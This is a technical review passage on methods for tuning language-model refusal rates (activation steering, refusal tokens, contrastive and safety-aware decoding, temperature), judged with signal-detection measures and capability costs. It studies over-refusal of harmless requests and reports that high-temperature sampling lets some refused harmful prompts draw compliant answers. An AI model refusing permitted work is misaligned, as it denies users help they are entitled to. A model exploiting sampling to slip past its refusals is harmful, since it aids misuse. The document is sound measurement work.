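In the earlier paper *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a drawback that F and H don't measure. They looked for refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, by collecting the features active while it refused one plainly dangerous request and testing which of them increased refusals when amplified. They then held the best one at a constant value, or clamp, for every request.

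The table compares steering at two clamp values with no steering and with a system prompt instructing the model to consider safety. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Setting | WildGuard prompts: F | WildGuard prompts: H | XSTest: F | XSTest: H | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.0% | 58.3% | 21.6% | 90.5% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 18.1% | 69.5% | 55.2% | 96.5% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
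| Clamp at 10 | 40.6% | 90.7% | 36.4% | 92.0% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Clamp at 12 | 68.4% | 96.0% | 45.6% | 94.0% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

On the WildGuard prompts, d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.6 at the lower clamp and 1.3 at the higher one. On XSTest, it fell from 2.1 to about 1.7 at both clamps. Steering mostly shifted the criterion, but it also made the model's refusals somewhat less accurate at separating harmful from harmless prompts.

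The fall in accuracy was much larger. At a clamp of 12, Phi-3 Mini solved fewer than half as many mathematics problems as before. The model was giving wrong answers, not refusing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its answers to the benchmarks, and on MMLU's multiple-choice questions it had developed a strong bias towards option C. The system prompt caused more over-refusal on XSTest than either clamp did but barely changed accuracy, so greater caution doesn't have to reduce accuracy this way.

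O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature linked to philosophy, which made Phi-3 Mini bring up Western philosophy in unrelated answers. Accuracy could fall further than it had with the refusal feature. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to an unusually high value, whatever the feature represents.

A similar test on Llama 3.1 8B gave a milder version of the same result. H on the WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8 to 80.0 per cent and F from 3.1 to 11.9 per cent, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.9 to 60.7 per cent. (The published rise in over-refusal on XSTest, from 8 to 60.65 per cent, is probably a copying error. The same figure appears as the GSM8K accuracy, and no whole number of XSTest's 250 safe prompts gives it.)

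These are small models from 2024, and O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly small autoencoder, so a more precise feature might degrade the model less. Still, with any control, two settings can have the same F and H while one leaves the model much less capable.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

Much of this cost arises because the edit applies to every request. A harmless question about algebra gets the same push towards refusal as a request for a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues suggested steering only when necessary, for example when a separate classifier finds a request suspicious. The edit becomes

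x′ = x + α · g(x) · r

where g(x) is a gate that is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones.

When the gate is exactly 0, the model responds as it would without steering. If the gate is always either 0 or 1, F can therefore rise by at most the share of harmless requests for which the gate wrongly opens. The gate is another classifier with its own trade-off curve. When α is so high that the model refuses every request for which the gate opens, the system behaves like a guard and a chat model in series. If the gate can also take values between 0 and 1, a small push on a harmless request grows in proportion to α.

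AlphaSteer, a method from 2025, makes the edit itself depend on the request. It multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds the result to them, rather than adding the same direction each time. The matrix is chosen so that the result is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. Harmless activations must therefore lie in, or very near, the matrix's null space, which is the set of vectors it turns into zero.

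If harmless requests in the model with two activations always have a second activation of zero, a matrix that responds only to the second activation would leave them all unchanged and still push a request at (5, 2) towards refusal. But the constraint covers only the kinds of harmless request used to find the null space. A harmless question about an unfamiliar subject might have a second activation of 1, and the matrix would push it towards refusal too. Whether that happens depends on how well the sample represents real use.

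Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, used a gate to repair a model that had lost many of its refusals. Context compression encodes a long prompt as a short set of vectors to save computing time. When they compressed entire requests, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on their harmful prompts fell from 62.8 to 10.9 per cent. They calculated a direction by comparing the vectors for each prompt with those for the same prompt plus a note that it broke safety guidelines. They then added this direction to each vector, multiplied by α and by the gate, which was a classifier's estimate that the vector represented something unsafe.

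| Mistral-7B | H on HarmBench | H on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed, α = 0 | 16.5% | 20.4% |
| Compressed, α = 0.5 | 24.0% | 41.9% |
| Compressed, α = 1 | 39.5% | 67.3% |
| Compressed, α = 1.5 | 50.0% | 76.5% |
| Compressed, α = 2 | 57.5% | 81.2% |
| Not compressed | 57.5% | 62.7% |

The gate kept over-refusal near zero at every strength. Without it, over-refusal rose substantially, especially in Llama 2. However, the safe prompts were easy. A language model had written them, and neither Mistral nor Llama 2 refused any of them before compression. The classifier had also trained on other prompts from the same collection. The harmful prompts in the table have no harmless counterparts, so the result doesn't show how much over-refusal would occur on a benchmark such as XSTest or the hard subset of OR-Bench.

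The table also shows how much the right strength depends on the prompts. At α = 1, the compressed model refused more AdvBench prompts than the original model did, so a developer who tested only on AdvBench might have settled on that strength. On HarmBench, however, its refusal rate was still 18 points lower than the original's. More generally, gains on standard prompts may not hold under other prompt distributions, according to a 2026 study of whether steering changes only the behaviour it is supposed to change (specificity). For a gated method, this applies to harmless prompts at least as much as to harmful ones.

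### Could a weaker vector have done the same?

OPIUM tries to make steering selective without a gate. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start with an ordinary refusal vector and adjust it until it meets two goals. On harmful prompts, activations at a later layer should match those of the model steered with the original vector. On harmless prompts, they should match those of the unsteered model. The new vector, v, minimises the sum of the two mismatches:

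(distance from the steered model on harmful prompts)² + λ · (distance from the unsteered model on harmless prompts)²

The weight λ determines how much the second goal counts, and v must have the same length as the original vector.

OPIUM adds the same vector v for every request. If refusal depended only on the position along one direction, no fixed vector could be selective, because it would move every request equally. OPIUM relies on the later layers responding differently to v for different requests.

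Aravindan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and 318 harmless ones from FalseReject, a set designed to provoke over-refusal. They compared the base model with OPIUM and with the original vector at one strength. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the calculated results of applying the original vector to only a random 27 per cent of requests.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless requests refused outright (F) | Harmless requests answered in full | Harmful compliance rate |
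|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.7% | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Original vector | 11.6% | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| OPIUM | 5.7% | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Original vector on a random 27% | 6.6% | 51.4% | 27.5% |

OPIUM causes less over-refusal than the original vector but loses most of the safety gain. Harmful compliance fell by 18 points with the original vector and by only 5 with OPIUM. Weakening the original vector would probably also reduce both over-refusal and the safety gain, so the useful comparison is between OPIUM and the original vector, weakened until its harmful compliance rate matches OPIUM's.

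Random steering is a crude substitute for that weaker vector, but it requires no assumption about how the model responds to intermediate strengths. At the same harmful compliance rate, the model would refuse about three more of the 318 harmless prompts with random steering than it did with OPIUM. A weaker vector would probably do a little better than random steering, because trade-off curves usually bow towards the top left. If the signal-detection formulas are used to draw the curve through the base model and the original vector, F is about 5.9 per cent, within one prompt of OPIUM's result. There is therefore no good evidence that OPIUM improved Qwen's trade-off on outright refusals.

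OPIUM did, however, answer 61.3 per cent of harmless requests in full, about 10 points more than random steering would have and 5 points more than the base model. A weaker version of a vector that reduces full answers seems unlikely to increase them. The improvement came from replacing partial answers with full ones, so it does not affect F and shows up only if partial help counts against the model.

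The advantage disappears on Llama 3.1 8B. Full answers to harmless requests were 43.7 per cent for the base model, 39.0 per cent with the original vector and 41.0 per cent with OPIUM. Outright refusals were 43.4, 48.1 and 45.9 per cent respectively, and harmful compliance was 25.3, 15.3 and 20.3 per cent. OPIUM is about halfway between the other two on all three measures, so steering a random half of requests with the original vector would have given about the same results.

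## Changing how the next token is chosen

Steering changes the activations a language model uses to compute its next token. A developer can instead change only the last step, where the model selects the token.

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the first few often determine whether the whole response is a refusal.

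In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B how to kill someone in Call of Duty, a video game. The most likely first tokens were "I" (60.8 per cent), "As" (20.7) and "It" (16.1), and the model continued from "I" into an apology. "Kill" and "Sure", which could have opened a useful answer, had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 per cent. Decoding controls change these probabilities, or the rule for choosing a token from them, so that the response can start differently.

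### A refusal token with a threshold

A threshold on the probability of an ordinary first token would work badly, because a token such as "I" can begin either a refusal or an answer. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained a model to begin every response with one of two new tokens, refuse or respond. The model emits the refuse token when that token's probability exceeds a threshold T. A developer can sweep T as they would a guard classifier's threshold, without running a second model.

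Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals from the CoCoNot dataset. They also trained some versions on about 1,000 near-boundary requests, which the model should answer even though they resemble ones it should refuse. The test had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 near-boundary ones.

Lowering T raised both refusal rates. When the training data included near-boundary requests, training with the token gave a better trade-off than the same training without it. The labels on the two plots of this sweep contradict each other about which plot shows the model trained on those requests. The published default rates, shown in the table with H calculated from F and the published F1, support the same conclusion about the token.

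| Training data | Refusal token | F | H | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | No | 31.8% | 91.7% | 1.9 |
| Refusals only | Yes | 32.9% | 94.7% | 2.1 |
| Refusals and near-boundary requests | No | 18.2% | 90.7% | 2.2 |
| Refusals and near-boundary requests | Yes | 13.3% | 93.1% | 2.6 |

In the versions with the token, the near-boundary requests cut over-refusal by more than half and lowered H by only 1.5 points, although the training data contained ten times as many refusals. The token also helped on its own, perhaps because it gave the model a clearer signal to learn from. That benefit may not be general. When Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Mistral model, d′ was about 2.6 with or without the token. F1 rose slightly, from 0.936 to 0.939, because the model refused more of everything.

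Only one of CoCoNot's five categories concerns safety. The others cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person with opinions. One question in the paper asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", which is by H. G. Wells. H in these results therefore covers every request the model should refuse, whatever the reason. Every version trained on CoCoNot refused at least 98.7 per cent of the safety requests, so the experiment shows little about how T affects refusals of harmful requests.

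On XSTest, the model with a single refuse token refused 16.4 per cent of safe prompts and 90.5 per cent of unsafe ones. When Jain and colleagues switched the token off, which amounts to setting T to 1, the rates fell to 5.6 and 63.5 per cent. The criterion rose by about 0.8, while d′ fell from 2.3 to 1.9, a drop that could be due to chance.

The token doesn't fully determine the text that follows, so the model could still refuse with the token off. The curve on XSTest therefore starts at (0.056, 0.635) instead of (0, 0), much as it does when a developer adds a guard to a model that already refuses some requests. In one count on CoCoNot, the judge labelled 46 of the 323 responses that began with the respond token as refusals, and 29 of the 1,048 that began with the refuse token as answers. Many of these 29 disclaimed any personal opinion and then answered the question.

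### An F1 of 0.841 for refusing everything

Jain and colleagues summarise their results with F1, which depends on the mix of requests in the test. A program that refused every request would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1,000 / 1,379, or 0.725. Its F1 would be

2 × 0.725 × 1 / (0.725 + 1) = 0.841.

This assumes that refusal is the positive class, and the published figures rule out the reverse. If answering were the positive class, the best model in the table above would have a recall of 86.7 per cent and an F1 of at most 0.929, but its published F1 is 0.940.

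The version of Llama trained only on ordinary conversations needlessly refused only 1.3 per cent of the near-boundary requests, but it scored 0.644, far below the 0.841 scored by the program that refuses everything. The scores that follow are all between 0.93 and 0.95, and they should be compared with 0.841 rather than zero.

Jain and colleagues also trained a model with a separate refuse token for each of the five categories, so a developer can set a threshold for each one. They lowered T to 0.1 for two categories with low refusal rates, requests for personal opinions and indeterminate requests.

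| Setting | F | H | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 100% | 100% | 0.841 |
| Five refuse tokens, default | 11.6% | 91.7% | 0.935 |
| Five refuse tokens, T = 0.1 for two categories | 11.9% | 93.8% | 0.946 |
| One refuse token, default | 13.3% | 93.1% | 0.940 |
| One refuse token, T = 0.1 | 22.8% | 96.0% | 0.938 |

The two category thresholds produced about 21 more correct refusals and one more needless refusal. Lowering the single token's threshold to 0.1 produced about 28 more correct refusals and 36 more needless ones. On these figures, separate thresholds look much better than one threshold.

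However, Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test requests. For each category, they tried nine values on the CoCoNot evaluation set, using the emitted token as a convenient substitute for the judge's label, and kept the value with the highest F1. This probably inflated the gain only a little, because they tried so few values on 1,379 requests, but choosing T on one half of the requests and measuring F1 on the other would have avoided the problem. The chosen value was also the lowest they tried, so an even lower T might have scored higher.

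The gain may not have come from treating the categories separately. By default, the model sampled its first token at random, whereas the thresholded version took the most probable token whenever no threshold applied. Removing that randomness could improve F1 by itself. It might also explain why the refusal rate for unsupported requests rose from 85.4 to 89.2 per cent even though the threshold for that category hadn't changed. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues added up the probabilities of all five refuse tokens and applied one threshold to the total. F1 was again 0.946 at the best threshold, T = 0.6.

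Separate thresholds may still help a developer who wants different policies for different subjects. When Jain and colleagues suppressed one category's token at a time, refusals in that category mostly fell, with little effect on the others. The exception was requests for personal opinions, which overlap with other categories. For example, a model could refuse a request for stock tips because it lacks current prices or because financial advice is risky.

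### Mixing in a more cautious model

The refusal token requires training the model that people will use. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, left that model unchanged and trained a cautious copy of it. They collected 36 harmful requests, had the model write responses, kept the ones that refused and fine-tuned the copy on them. During generation, both versions calculate probabilities for the next token, and the method combines them with a decoding weight, w:

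P(token) = p_model(token) + w · [p_copy(token) − p_model(token)]

The formula gives the original model at w = 0 and the copy at w = 1. Values of w above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two. The formula applies only to tokens that both versions rank highly, and a final step rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the only possible first tokens are "Sure", which leads to an answer, and "Sorry", which leads to a refusal. For a harmful request, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.20 and the copy gives it 0.70. For a harmless request that sounds alarming, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.25. Greedy decoding picks "Sorry" when its combined value exceeds 0.5.

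| w | "Sorry", harmful request | "Sorry", harmless request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Answers both |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Answers both |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | Refuses only the harmful request |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.45 | Refuses only the harmful request |
| 3 | 1.70 | 0.65 | Refuses both |

Values above 1 aren't real probabilities, but greedy decoding only picks the token with the higher value. At w = 3, the combination refuses the harmless request even though the model and its copy would each have answered it, so a large w can introduce over-refusal.

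The decoding weight also differs from a threshold because it can change how requests rank by likelihood of refusal. As w rises, a request on which the two versions disagree strongly moves further than one on which they nearly agree, and can overtake it. Changing w can therefore improve or worsen d′ as well as shift the criterion.

Xu and colleagues used w = 3 and applied the formula only to the first two tokens, because they reasoned that using it throughout could make responses too conservative and slow down generation. Vicuna, an open chat model, responded without a refusal phrase to 17 per cent of one benchmark's direct harmful requests before this change and 1 per cent after it. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of response quality, fell only slightly, from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10. However, in 31 of 250 responses, a model refused at first and then agreed, which changing only the first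 two tokens can't prevent.

They also varied w on Vicuna and found that the rate of harmful responses fell until w reached about 3, then levelled off. A trade-off curve also needs the over-refusal rate at each value of w, which they did not report. MT-Bench scores can't substitute for it, since the benchmark's ordinary questions are unlikely to provoke many refusals.

Later tests of SafeDecoding gave mixed results. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) used the same default settings and found that the method preserved helpfulness but only slightly improved safety on adult content. Other tests found that it greatly increased over-refusal in some models.

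### Sweeping the decoding weight

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a whole curve in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*. They measured safety and utility at various fixed values of w between 0 and 1, testing utility on mathematics problems and the harmless requests in FalseReject. At high values of w, attacks succeeded less often, but utility fell almost linearly. At low values, lowering w further reduced safety without improving utility. No fixed value gave both high safety and high utility.

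Any control with a real trade-off would produce a similar result, so the sweep doesn't show that w is an especially poor control. Shen and colleagues did not define how high was high enough. Over-refusal may not account for all of the lost utility, because raising w also moved the output towards a less capable model. The cautious model was a much smaller relative of the main one, with 1.1 billion parameters in Vicuna's case, compared with 7 billion for Vicuna itself.

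Shen and colleagues also ran the sweep on their own method, not the original SafeDecoding. Their method uses the cautious model only when the two models' probabilities have differed enough over recent tokens. The curve might have a different shape if the formula applied to the first two tokens of every response.

They solved this by choosing w separately for each request. Before answering, the main model rates the request from 0 to 10 on severity, how directly someone could act on the answer, signs of evading safety rules, and how specific the target is. The two highest scores other than severity are averaged, and the result is then averaged with severity. The overall risk is this number or the severity score, whichever is larger. With a severity of 4 and other scores of 8, 6 and 2, the risk is (4 + 7) / 2, or 5.5. A risk above 5 sets w to 0.9, and any other risk sets it to 0.1.

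These ratings make the method a classifier with a threshold of 5, and its mistakes affect w. The table shows the published scores for useful responses to FalseReject's harmless requests. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Vicuna | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 79.2 | 22.0 | 60.0 |
| SafeDecoding | 49.9 | 29.7 | 49.9 |
| w chosen for each request | 65.0 | 16.5 | 45.1 |

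Choosing w for each request lowered the score of all three models, by 5.5 to about 15 points. This is hard to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' claim that their method reduces unsafe responses in Vicuna and Llama "without increasing false rejection." Their method did better than SafeDecoding on Vicuna but worse on the other two models. SafeDecoding raised Llama's score above that of the unmodified model, so the same method can change different models' scores in opposite directions.

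In an earlier method, *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), a small cautious model drafts several tokens. The method switches between favouring safety and favouring utility during the response, depending on how often the drafts match the large model's predictions. In Qi and colleagues' tests, it raised average over-refusal from 32.6 to 72.0 per cent in Llama 3, but only from 14.8 to 16.2 per cent in Qwen3.

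### Adding or subtracting refusal

Qi and colleagues' own method, adaptive contrastive decoding, runs a single model with and without the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and subtracts the token scores without the prompt from those with it. It converts the differences into a probability distribution, called the refusal distribution, which is highest for the tokens that the prompt favours most. The method then either adds this distribution to the prompted model's probabilities or subtracts it, with a weight of 4.5. In the Call of Duty example, subtraction raised the probability of "Kill" from 0.9 to 90.3 per cent and that of "Sure" from 0.4 to 9.7 per cent.

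Qi and colleagues add the refusal distribution if two conditions hold, and otherwise subtract it. First, the prompted model's most probable token must also be the unprompted model's. They test this by requiring 1 divided by the token's rank in the unprompted model to be at least 0.9, and a rank of 2 gives only 0.5. Second, the unprompted model's highest probability must be at least 0.9 times the prompted model's.

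The idea is that a model refuses a clearly harmful request with or without the prompt, but its refusal of a harmless one is less certain. If the prompted model gave "I" a probability near 1 in the Call of Duty example, the unprompted model's 0.608 would be too low, and the method would subtract refusal. A nearly certain refusal would meet both conditions and become even more likely.

Qi and colleagues compared this rule with always adding and always subtracting. The table gives each method's average refusal rates for Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, with d′ calculated from the averages.

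| Method | F | H | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 29.5% | 99.48% | 3.1 |
| Always add | 48.0% | 99.85% | 3.0 |
| Always subtract | 14.8% | 97.48% | 3.0 |
| Adaptive | 19.2% | 99.55% | 3.5 |

The first three methods have almost the same d′, so they could be three points on one curve. The adaptive method lies above that curve, with about the same H as the unmodified model and a third less over-refusal. This is better evidence of improvement than a lower F alone, because the table also shows what the fixed versions of the control achieve.

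The advantage is uncertain, partly because H is so close to 100 per cent that a handful of responses could change d′ noticeably. Llama 3 refused eight fewer of AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts with the method than without it, but averaging three prompt sets equally, despite their different sizes, hides most of that fall. Qi and colleagues also seem to have chosen the weight of 4.5 using the same kinds of prompt on which they report results. They tried only four values, from 3.5 to 5, on Llama 3. As the weight rose, over-refusal fell steadily, while refusals of harmful prompts rose and then fell.

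A simpler control might achieve much of the same improvement. Reinforcing nearly certain refusals and reversing hesitant ones is similar to using a refusal token with a high T. Qi and colleagues did not compare their method with a plain threshold on the model's refusal probability, so it is unclear how much the second run and the refusal distribution add.

### Why temperature isn't simply a criterion

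Temperature is the most familiar decoding control. The model divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a temperature near 0 makes the most likely token almost certain.

Suppose a model's first token is always either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the probability of "Sorry" is 0.9 for every harmful request and 0.1 for every harmless one. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives H = 90 per cent and F = 10 per cent. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. H falls to 75 per cent and F rises to 25 per cent. The criterion stays at 0, while d′ drops from 2.6 to 1.3. In this example, raising the temperature moves the model towards the chance diagonal rather than along its curve.

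In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature acts as a criterion when models answer factual questions. Three models each answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. Cacioli used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence in it, and measured how well this confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. If temperature only moved the criterion, that separation would stay the same.

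Raising the temperature from the lowest to the highest setting increased the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation, by 0.07 to 0.15. It also raised the criterion. The models gave fewer correct answers, and the accuracy of the Llama 3 base model on one question set fell from 59.2 to 33.6 per cent. Cacioli attributes the better separation to a wider spread of confidence values at high temperatures, not to any gain in knowledge.

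We can't assume that refusals behave the same way. In Cacioli's study, changing the temperature can change the model's answer, and therefore whether a trial counts as correct or incorrect. In a refusal test, a harmful request stays harmful whatever the model writes. Cacioli also sorted answers by a confidence value, whereas F and H depend only on whether each response is a refusal, so a wider spread of confidence values would not by itself change either rate. The study still gives a reason for caution when using d′, because the data departed from the equal-variance assumption in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature.

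Direct tests on refusals have found small effects at ordinary temperatures. Cui and colleagues saw little change, and so did Qi and colleagues between temperatures of 0 and 0.8. Over that range, average over-refusal fell from 32.6 to 30.0 per cent in Llama 3 and changed even less in Gemma 2 and Qwen3. Many refusals may be too probable for temperature to matter much. Doubling the temperature lowers a probability of 0.9999 only to about 0.99.

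The effect is larger at a temperature of 2, where *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that seven models kept an average of 91.9 per cent of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding. Some of the lost refusals were of harmless requests, so the loss doesn't equal the fall in H. With ten samples per prompt, between 14.5 and 38.2 per cent of the prompts that a model had refused drew at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal. The paper proposes beginning each response with greedy decoding, keeping the result if it is a refusal, and otherwise starting again at the high temperature. This raised the share of refusals kept to 98.3 per cent.

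A model can also stay at the same operating point while refusing different requests each time, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in F and H. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated each prompt with several random seeds. Depending on the model, 12 to 24 per cent of prompts switched between refusal and compliance at a temperature of 1, and 5 to 12 per cent did so even at a temperature of 0.

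## What the controls share, and how to compare two curves

System prompts, guard thresholds, steering, refusal tokens and decoding weights can all make a system refuse more or less without retraining the model for each setting. They differ in who can use them and how much work it takes to draw a curve. In the table, a control is ordered if its settings lie on a scale, so a developer can pick a value between two others.

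| Control | Ordered? | Range covered | Access needed | Cost of each extra point | Effect on ordinary capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Scattered points, hard to predict | The text before the conversation | New responses to every test request | Usually small |
| Guard threshold | Yes | From the chat model's own point to refusing everything | The guard's scores | Almost nothing | None on requests it lets through |
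| Steering strength | Yes | Both sides of the unsteered point, up to refusing nearly everything | The model's activations | New responses to every test request | Can fall sharply at high strength |
| Refusal-token threshold | Yes | From the refusals that remain with the token off to refusing nearly everything | Fine-tuning, then first-token probabilities | Almost nothing after two responses per request | Probably little from moving the threshold |
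| Decoding weight | Yes | From the original model to the more cautious one and beyond | Token probabilities from two models or two prompts | New responses to every test request | Small if it affects only the first few tokens |

The controls differ greatly in how many responses they require. Testing 20 system prompts or 20 steering strengths on 850 requests takes 17,000 responses. A guard that screens requests needs only 850 responses from the chat model and 850 scores. A model with one refuse token and one respond token can begin a response in only two ways, so generating one response with each token per request, 1,700 in total, covers every threshold.

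In their comparison of methods, Jain and colleagues credit steering and refusal tokens with letting a developer calibrate refusal rates without retraining, but they don't credit system prompts with this. That seems a little harsh, since a developer can test many prompts and keep the one with the best rates.

### Moving along a curve or changing it

A control moves a system along a fixed curve if it changes only the threshold for refusing and not how the system ranks requests by likelihood of refusal. A control that changes this ranking can change the curve itself.

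One test is to count reversals, which are requests that the looser setting refuses but the stricter one answers. If the order of requests is fixed, the stricter setting refuses everything the looser one did, and more. Suppose one prompt makes a model refuse 10 of 250 harmless requests and a stricter prompt makes it refuse 25. If the 25 include all of the original 10, a lower threshold could explain the change. If the model now answers 6 of those 10, the order has probably changed too. Some reversals can also occur by chance, because a model can respond differently to the same request, so the researcher should run the looser setting twice to see how many to expect.

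Reversals don't show whether the new order is better. To test that, the researcher needs a score for each request at both settings, such as the log-probability of refusing minus that of answering. Sweeping a threshold over each set of scores gives two curves to compare. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly shift the criterion on average, but a developer would need a test like this to learn what a particular prompt does to a particular model.

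Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, made this comparison for a related decision, whether a situation calls for action, such as using a tool. They steered four models towards acting, then trained a copy of each to reproduce the steered model's answers without steering. The copies acted more readily on every outside benchmark. On the five benchmarks with suitable scores, the area under the curve stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

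Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points on held-out questions like those used in training, compared with 1 to 5 points for copying the steered model. The models also got better at distinguishing cases that warranted an action from cases that didn't.

However, Dong and colleagues chose steering strengths that left this ability roughly unchanged, so their result shows only that steering can move the criterion by itself at some strengths. For two of the four models, their tests on held-out questions found no significant change in ability but couldn't rule out a meaningful one.

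The same question arises when a developer replaces one model with another. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents abstain from tasks they should not carry out. Between two generations of DeepSeek model, d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32) while the criterion rose by 0.27, so the later model was more likely to act but hardly better at telling the tasks apart. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, both measures rose, and a new threshold alone could not have raised d′.

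### Why different controls give different curves

For a given model, the three curves start at the same operating point, where the guard is off and the steering strength and decoding weight are zero. They can separate as soon as a developer turns one of these controls up, because each control ranks requests differently. A guard might score the question about killing a Python process as more harmful than a politely worded request for help with fraud, while steering might make the model refuse the fraud request first.

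Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, compared several controls on Qwen3.5-4B. One was an ordinary refusal direction. Two others were small add-ons trained on synthetic documents about the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. One add-on changes the model's weights, and the other changes its activations by an amount that depends on the text. To isolate the effect of the principles, Lowet and Kurzeja subtracted a matching add-on trained on documents about careful work. Varying a strength, α, traces a curve for each of these three controls. Two system prompts appear on the same plots as single points.

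The plots show how often the model resisted attempts to bypass its safety training against how often it answered harmless requests. When these attempts ran over several messages, the weight add-on dominated the refusal direction at every strength tested. The activation add-on defended better than the refusal direction only at α = 1 or above, where it also caused more over-refusal. On single-message attempts, the controls, including the system prompts, did about equally well.

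The system prompts became less effective when long passages from unrelated books separated them from the harmful request. Eventually the prompted model did worse than the same model without a system prompt, while the other controls remained effective. A system prompt's operating point on short test requests may therefore be a poor predictor of its operating point in long conversations.

We shouldn't conclude that weight add-ons are generally better than prompts. Two prompts are a small sample of what a developer could write, and the benefits of the add-ons were smaller and less consistent in three other model families.

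### Capability as a third axis

O'Brien and colleagues found that steering reduced mathematics accuracy. Neither F nor H measures losses like this, so capability needs to be measured separately. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) measures it in four ways.

One capability test may miss some of the losses a control causes. At their standard strength, Lowet and Kurzeja's add-ons barely affected general knowledge or mathematics but lowered success rates in coding and tool use. Losses also depend on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared methods for steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty and compassion. One stayed within about three points of the original model's accuracy on MMLU, while another lost 16 points when steering for honesty.

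A researcher can treat capability as a third coordinate, so that one setting dominates another only if it is at least as good on F, H and accuracy. It is simpler to set a limit in advance, such as a one-point loss on each capability test, and draw the curve only through settings within that limit.

Severe damage to the model can also distort F and H. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a search for refusal phrases with an independent judge on 160 responses, 20 at each of eight steering strengths. The two methods agreed on 78.1 per cent of responses overall, but on only 50 per cent at the highest strength, where the model produced repetitive nonsense. The judge classed ten of the responses at that strength as refusals, and the phrase search must have missed at least nine of them. A curve based on that search could bend downwards at high strengths even though the model was not giving any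 more harmful help.

### Dominance and crossing

One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both error rates and better on one. One curve dominates another if its H is higher at every F compared. If each curve is higher over part of the range, the curves cross and neither dominates.

Here are made-up results for steering and system prompts on the same model.

| F | H with steering | H with system prompts |
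|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 76% |
| 5% | 84% | 85% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 20% | 94% | 91% |

The curves cross between F = 5 and F = 10 per cent. A system prompt is the better choice for a developer who can tolerate 2 per cent over-refusal, and steering is better for one who can tolerate 20 per cent. The area under the whole curve would be a poor guide for either developer, because four-fifths of the horizontal axis lies above F = 20 per cent.

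The usual solution is to compare H at one value of F, on the same harmless prompts. The researcher should choose that value to suit the product's needs, before seeing the results. In *Gate AI*, a company preprint about a detector for malicious prompts, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) reset the detector's threshold to match each competitor's published false-positive rate. This is fairer than comparing default thresholds, but it requires competitors to publish that rate. The main competitor had not published one for three test sets, so Goehausen and Sousa assumed 1 per cent, and those comparisons may not be at the same F.

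### Mixing two settings at random

A developer isn't limited to the settings on a measured curve. Suppose a model has these three:

| Setting | F | H |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4% | 70% |
| Middle | 10% | 74% |
| Strict | 20% | 94% |

Suppose the developer sends each request to the strict setting with probability 0.25 and otherwise to the loose one. Of 1,000 harmful requests, about 750 go to the loose setting, which refuses 525, and about 250 go to the strict setting, which refuses 235. The total is 760 refusals, so H is 76 per cent. Of 1,000 harmless requests, the loose setting refuses 30 and the strict setting refuses 50, so F is 8 per cent.

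In general, if the strict setting receives a share p of the requests, the combined rates are:

F = (1 − p) · F_loose + p · F_strict

H = (1 − p) · H_loose + p · H_strict

As p rises from 0 to 1, the operating point moves along the straight line from the loose setting to the strict one. At p = 0.375 it reaches F = 10 per cent and H = 79 per cent, five points above the middle setting. This mixture dominates the middle setting, although neither the loose nor the strict setting does so alone.

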